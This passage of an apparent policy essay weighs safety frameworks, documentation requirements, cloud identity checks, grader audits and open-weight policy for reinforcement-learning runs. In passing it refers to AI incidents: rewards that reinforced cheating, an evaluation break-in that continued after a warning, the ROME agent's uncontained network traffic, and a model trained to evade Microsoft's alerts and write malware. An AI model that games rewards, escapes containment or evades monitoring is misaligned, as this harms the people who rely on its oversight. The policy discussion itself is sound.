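| Pause the run if nobody answers an alert | Yes |
| Attack the sandbox to find weaknesses | Partly |
| Get a dissenting report from a colleague | No |
| Give several senior leaders a veto | No |

A good framework could supply most of the feasible items by default. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* offers a template for developers just below the frontier, starting with cheap preliminary tests and reserving expensive measures for models that do well on them. A similar approach to RL runs would make more sense than requiring students to appoint a chief scientist.

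Documentation would have helped most in the two accidents. A review of the training tasks might have caught the faulty rewards that reinforced cheating at OpenAI, and a safety case for ROME would have had to explain how the team contained the agent's network traffic. Documentation might not have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI's staff had a warning in June and let the evaluation continue. An automatic pause would have been more useful there, provided that the monitors covered the evaluation. Documentation would not have helped with Dante-7B, because the model did exactly what Avery wanted. A safety case can show that a model is likely to do only what its developer intends, but that offers no protection when the developer is a criminal who wants malware.

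It also isn't clear who would enforce the requirement. A few days earlier, OpenAI had said its proposed international standards were not meant as a licensing system or as mandatory testing before release, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a federal law instead. The law would require companies to assess the risks before every new training run and allow a regulator to block a dangerous model's release, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

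Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* gives a reason to worry about moving from requiring documents to requiring permission. It argues that a supposedly voluntary federal testing programme, which President Trump ordered in 2026, quickly became a licensing system for model releases, although nobody knew what a company had to do to pass. Small companies probably can't negotiate with officials over unclear requirements the way large ones can. OpenAI and Anthropic could also gain from rules that are too expensive for smaller competitors to follow.

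### Checks on customers

Cloud companies could check who rents their chips. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting requirement was based on an executive order that Trump revoked a year later. California's SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to ask for a customer's identity and business purpose, but only when the customer bought enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill.

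A check that starts at 10²⁶ FLOP would not have covered Avery's eight rented chips. Checking everybody would have included him, but he works for a real security company and would have passed. The main benefit of checking everybody is a record that investigators can use after a crime, which may deter some criminals. Others will use stolen accounts or a provider in another country, or hide their location as the Russia-based drone team did.

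Identity checks would mostly burden small users. A $10 check would add less than 1% to Avery's bill but more than double the cost of the $9 Tina run. Providers could reduce this burden by checking each customer only once. They still could not check people who use their own hardware, such as the Zurich researchers who trained the Swift racing drone on a single workstation.

Hosted training services such as Tinker are in a better position because the provider sees the model's answers and could also ask to see the grader. A reward for avoiding Microsoft's alerts reveals a run's purpose much more clearly than the programs the model writes. But graders are often a company's most valuable secret, and a dishonest customer could submit a harmless grader and use another. Random checks of whether the submitted grader produces the scores used in training would make that riskier.

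### Public computing power and open models

Other public policies aim to widen access. In January 2024, the US National Science Foundation began piloting the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers free computing time, data and models from government agencies and companies. SB 53 also sets up a consortium to design CalCompute, a public cloud platform to expand "safe and equitable AI research", according to a California Legislature analysis. New York's RAISE Act exempts the state's own version, the Empire AI consortium.

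Supporters of these programmes argue that companies otherwise do most of the research on large models and decide what to publish. With public computing power, university teams could test whether a form of reward hacking gets worse in larger models and investigate accidents like ROME's without asking the developer for help.

Computing grants would probably add very little risk. A grant could pay for something harmful, and an allocation of 10,000 H100-hours would cover Avery's training 18 times. But the computing for that training cost $1,350, so expense was never what stopped criminals from copying him, and applicants for public computing time normally have to describe their projects to reviewers. The benefits are also limited, because money for chips doesn't buy good environments, experienced staff or physical safeguards, such as a fence around the robots that kicked children.

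Federal policy has mostly favoured open weights too. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, found too little evidence to justify restricting them and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further and encouraged open models, partly because startups and academics depend on them. The main objection is that monitoring may reveal a danger only after the weights are public, when nobody can recall them.

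An American restriction would in any case have missed the starting models for Dante-7B, ROME, TinyZero and Tina, which were all Chinese.
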